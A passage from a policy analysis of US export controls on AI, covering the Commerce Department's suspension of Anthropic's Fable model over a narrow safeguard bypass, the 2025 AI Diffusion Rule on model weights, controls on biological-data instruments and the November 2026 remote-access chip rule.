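Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the bypass was narrow. It later tested other models on the problems in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also shown how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

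Some observers suspected the government of acting on a grudge, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security said it was unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic's models, and that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. Bove adds, citing Politico, that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

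That last detail fits both explanations. If the request came before the letter, officials may have thought Anthropic had ignored a warning, or they may have been glad of a reason to punish a company that had defied them before. On 26 June, another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. This counts a little against a pure vendetta, because officials were evidently nervous about more than one company's models, though Anthropic was the one they gave an order rather than a request.

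Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence on the danger, but the company had a strong interest in the result. It says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the tests are right, the suspension prevented very little, because anyone blocked from Fable could get the same help elsewhere. A government that hears of a bypass on a Friday afternoon can't immediately know how serious it is, so a pause of a few days would have been easy to defend. The remaining two weeks are harder to justify, especially to customers who received no explanation from the government.

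Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argues that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States had already tried to control exports of AI models in general. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also required licences to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The main worry was that a rival state might obtain the weights and run the model without restrictions.

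The rule applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not have covered purely biological models, which use far fewer. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. The rule would therefore have covered fewer and fewer models if open-weight developers had caught up.

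On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule's control on model weights remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though people often describe the rule as withdrawn in 2025.

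### Why published models fall outside export controls

Open weights were exempt because US export rules, with a few exceptions, don't apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Journal articles and files that anyone can download both qualify. A related exclusion covers fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Exempting published material protects science and free speech, and saves officials from trying to control what is already public.

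The exclusion is awkward for biosecurity because the government has more control over models that their developers control more carefully. Anthropic kept its weights private, screened requests and stored records of use, so the government could order it to switch the models off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June could have stopped it from running its own copy for customers, but every downloaded copy would have kept working. The rules would probably no longer have applied to the weights.

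The same is true of biological AI tools. Evo 2 is published, so export rules generally don't reach its weights. Google DeepMind gives out the weights of AlphaFold 3 on request and forbids users to share them, so they probably don't count as published. Exporting them still wouldn't require a licence in most cases, because most unlisted items can go to most countries without one, but BIS could require one if it became worried about the tool. A university group that followed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's advice on managed access could likewise subject its tool to rules that it would have avoided by uploading the file to Hugging Face. Academics who fear that paperwork have one more reason to publish everything.

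The June order may also have made downloadable models more attractive abroad. Cyber Security News reports that the European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes governments' growing interest in AI that they control themselves. Businesses that relied on Fable learned that they could lose access to it on a Friday evening. They can't lose access to a downloaded open-weight model from China in that way, even if it is somewhat weaker. Moonshot usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and according to Anthropic, one of them could already do what had alarmed the government.

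### Controls on instruments that produce biological data

Another rule from January 2025 avoids the problem of published models by applying before anyone has the data to train one. BIS placed export controls on certain advanced flow cytometers and mass spectrometers, so sales to China and various other countries need a licence. A flow cytometer passes cells one at a time through a laser beam and measures many features of each. A mass spectrometer identifies molecules, such as the proteins in a sample, by their mass. The rule does not cover the simpler instruments that hospitals use every day.

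BIS reasoned that these instruments produce large amounts of detailed biological data, which developers can use to train biological AI tools. A country with better data could build better tools, some of which could help with weapons or other military uses. Restricting the instruments should slow data collection and therefore the development of the tools. The argument for Biosecurity Data Levels also depends on new experimental measurements being scarce, but that proposal targets measurements of dangerous viruses. The BIS rule restricts instruments that can be used in both virus and cancer research, and most of the research it hinders will be harmless.

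An instrument shares most of the features that make chemical precursors easier to control than downloaded models, and it also needs servicing and spare parts.

There seems to be no public evidence that the rule has slowed the development of any biological AI tool. Such evidence would be hard to collect because researchers would need to know which sales BIS refused, what the buyers did instead, and which models they would otherwise have trained. Any effect might take years to appear, and it would probably be small because laboratories abroad already own many such machines, companies in Japan and Europe make them too, and a laboratory that can't buy one can pay another laboratory to take the measurements. The rule also doesn't restrict data that scientists have already published.

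### Export controls on AI after June

In November 2026 BIS addressed remote access again, this time for chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, meant to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in a third country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This narrows the route by which Zhipu could have rented computing power abroad, but most biological AI tools need far less than the limit.

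The rule is easier to apply than the June letter because it depends on where a customer company has its headquarters, not on which passport each user holds. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the exporter must also assume that the use is prohibited if a foreign data centre can't or won't explain how it checks its customers. A similar presumption could work for hosts of high-risk biological tools, giving them a reason to know their customers before anyone asks.

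Lawyers have the same doubts about its legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, and that Congress still hasn't passed the act. The rule also lets BIS send individual companies further "is informed" letters about specified items.

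No second letter about an AI model appears to have become public by December 2026. The government doesn't normally publish these letters, so a developer might have received one and complied without announcing it, though it would have had great difficulty hiding a shutdown as large as Anthropic's.
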